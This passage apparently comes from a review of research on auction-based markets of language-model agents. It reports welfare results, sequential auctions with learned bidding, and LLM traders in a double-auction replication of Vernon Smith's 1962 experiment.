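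The researchers tested the auction on scored answers from 110 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare at a typical equilibrium and 98.8% at a deliberately chosen bad one. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average score on that type achieved 89.4%. In a small market with one strong general model and three weak specialists, the bad equilibrium lost 5.1%. Replacing one specialist with a second general model reduced the loss to 0.8%.

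However, the researchers computed the approximate equilibrium bids in these tests from the true distribution of values, and no language model placed a bid. The theorems also assume that agents are at a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, know what a prompt is worth to them and never bid more than that. Language models may not know what a prompt is worth to them, because they are poor judges of their own chances of success and token costs, according to *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026).

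### Auctions along a chain of agents

Gemp and colleagues studied tasks with several steps. An agent buys the unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent in another auction. The agent that completes the task collects the final reward, and the resale prices pass part of it back to the agents that worked on the task earlier. The language models that do the work stay fixed, while a small network attached to each agent learns how much to bid.

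The chain breaks if a step has only one possible buyer. That buyer learns to pay almost nothing, so the agent before it can't cover its computing costs and drops out. In a simulated translation market, two of the four learning methods kept the chain going with two competitors for each step, and all four methods did so with four competitors.

The researchers then built a market for answering questions using separate collections of documents. Two agents competed to search each collection, and another agent wrote the answer.

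| Method | Success rate | Cost per task, cents |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.03 |
| Market, small model, first learning method | 73.4% | 0.10 |
| Market, small model, second learning method | 40.0% | 0.05 |
| Single agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.06 |

The two markets used the same auction, so the difference of 33 percentage points came from how the agents learned to bid. Mirror descent lowers an agent's bid relative to its estimated value after a win and raises it after a loss. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, compares each profit with the agent's past average. As competition increased and profits shrank, even a winning bid earned less than that average, so the agents learned to bid too little. An operator that adopts this auction therefore also needs to know how its bidders learn.

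The market wasn't fully decentralised either, because a central language model rated each agent's relevance to the task and the bidding networks used those ratings. The design also assumes that agents care only about the profit from their current transaction.

### Language models in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade happens when one side accepts the other's price. Stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that trading prices in such a market quickly approach the equilibrium price, even though each trader knows only the highest price they would pay or the lowest they would accept.

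In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round, with private limits between $0.75 and $3.25. At equilibrium, six units trade at $2. The table shows the range over five rounds, with the models' results averaged over ten runs. Price dispersion measures how far prices were from $2, as a percentage.

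| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per round | Price dispersion, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 5.5–6.2 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 3.3–5.4 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 2.2–3.8 | 15.6% |
| People, 1962 | – | 5–7 | 3.5% |

Struski and colleagues conclude that the models' markets were less efficient than people's markets. The human data they report contain prices and trades but no direct measure of efficiency, so this conclusion rests mainly on how much closer people's prices came to equilibrium. The smallest model did best, but the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of model size.

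Most of the models' offers improved on the previous one by a single cent. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap between the best offers to buy and sell had almost closed. A round allowed only 300 turns, or about 14 per agent, so many rounds ended before profitable trades took place. More turns might have allowed more trades, but the market would still have been slow. The double auction doesn't require a central party to know traders' values or costs, but traders must be willing to accept a smaller profit before time runs out.
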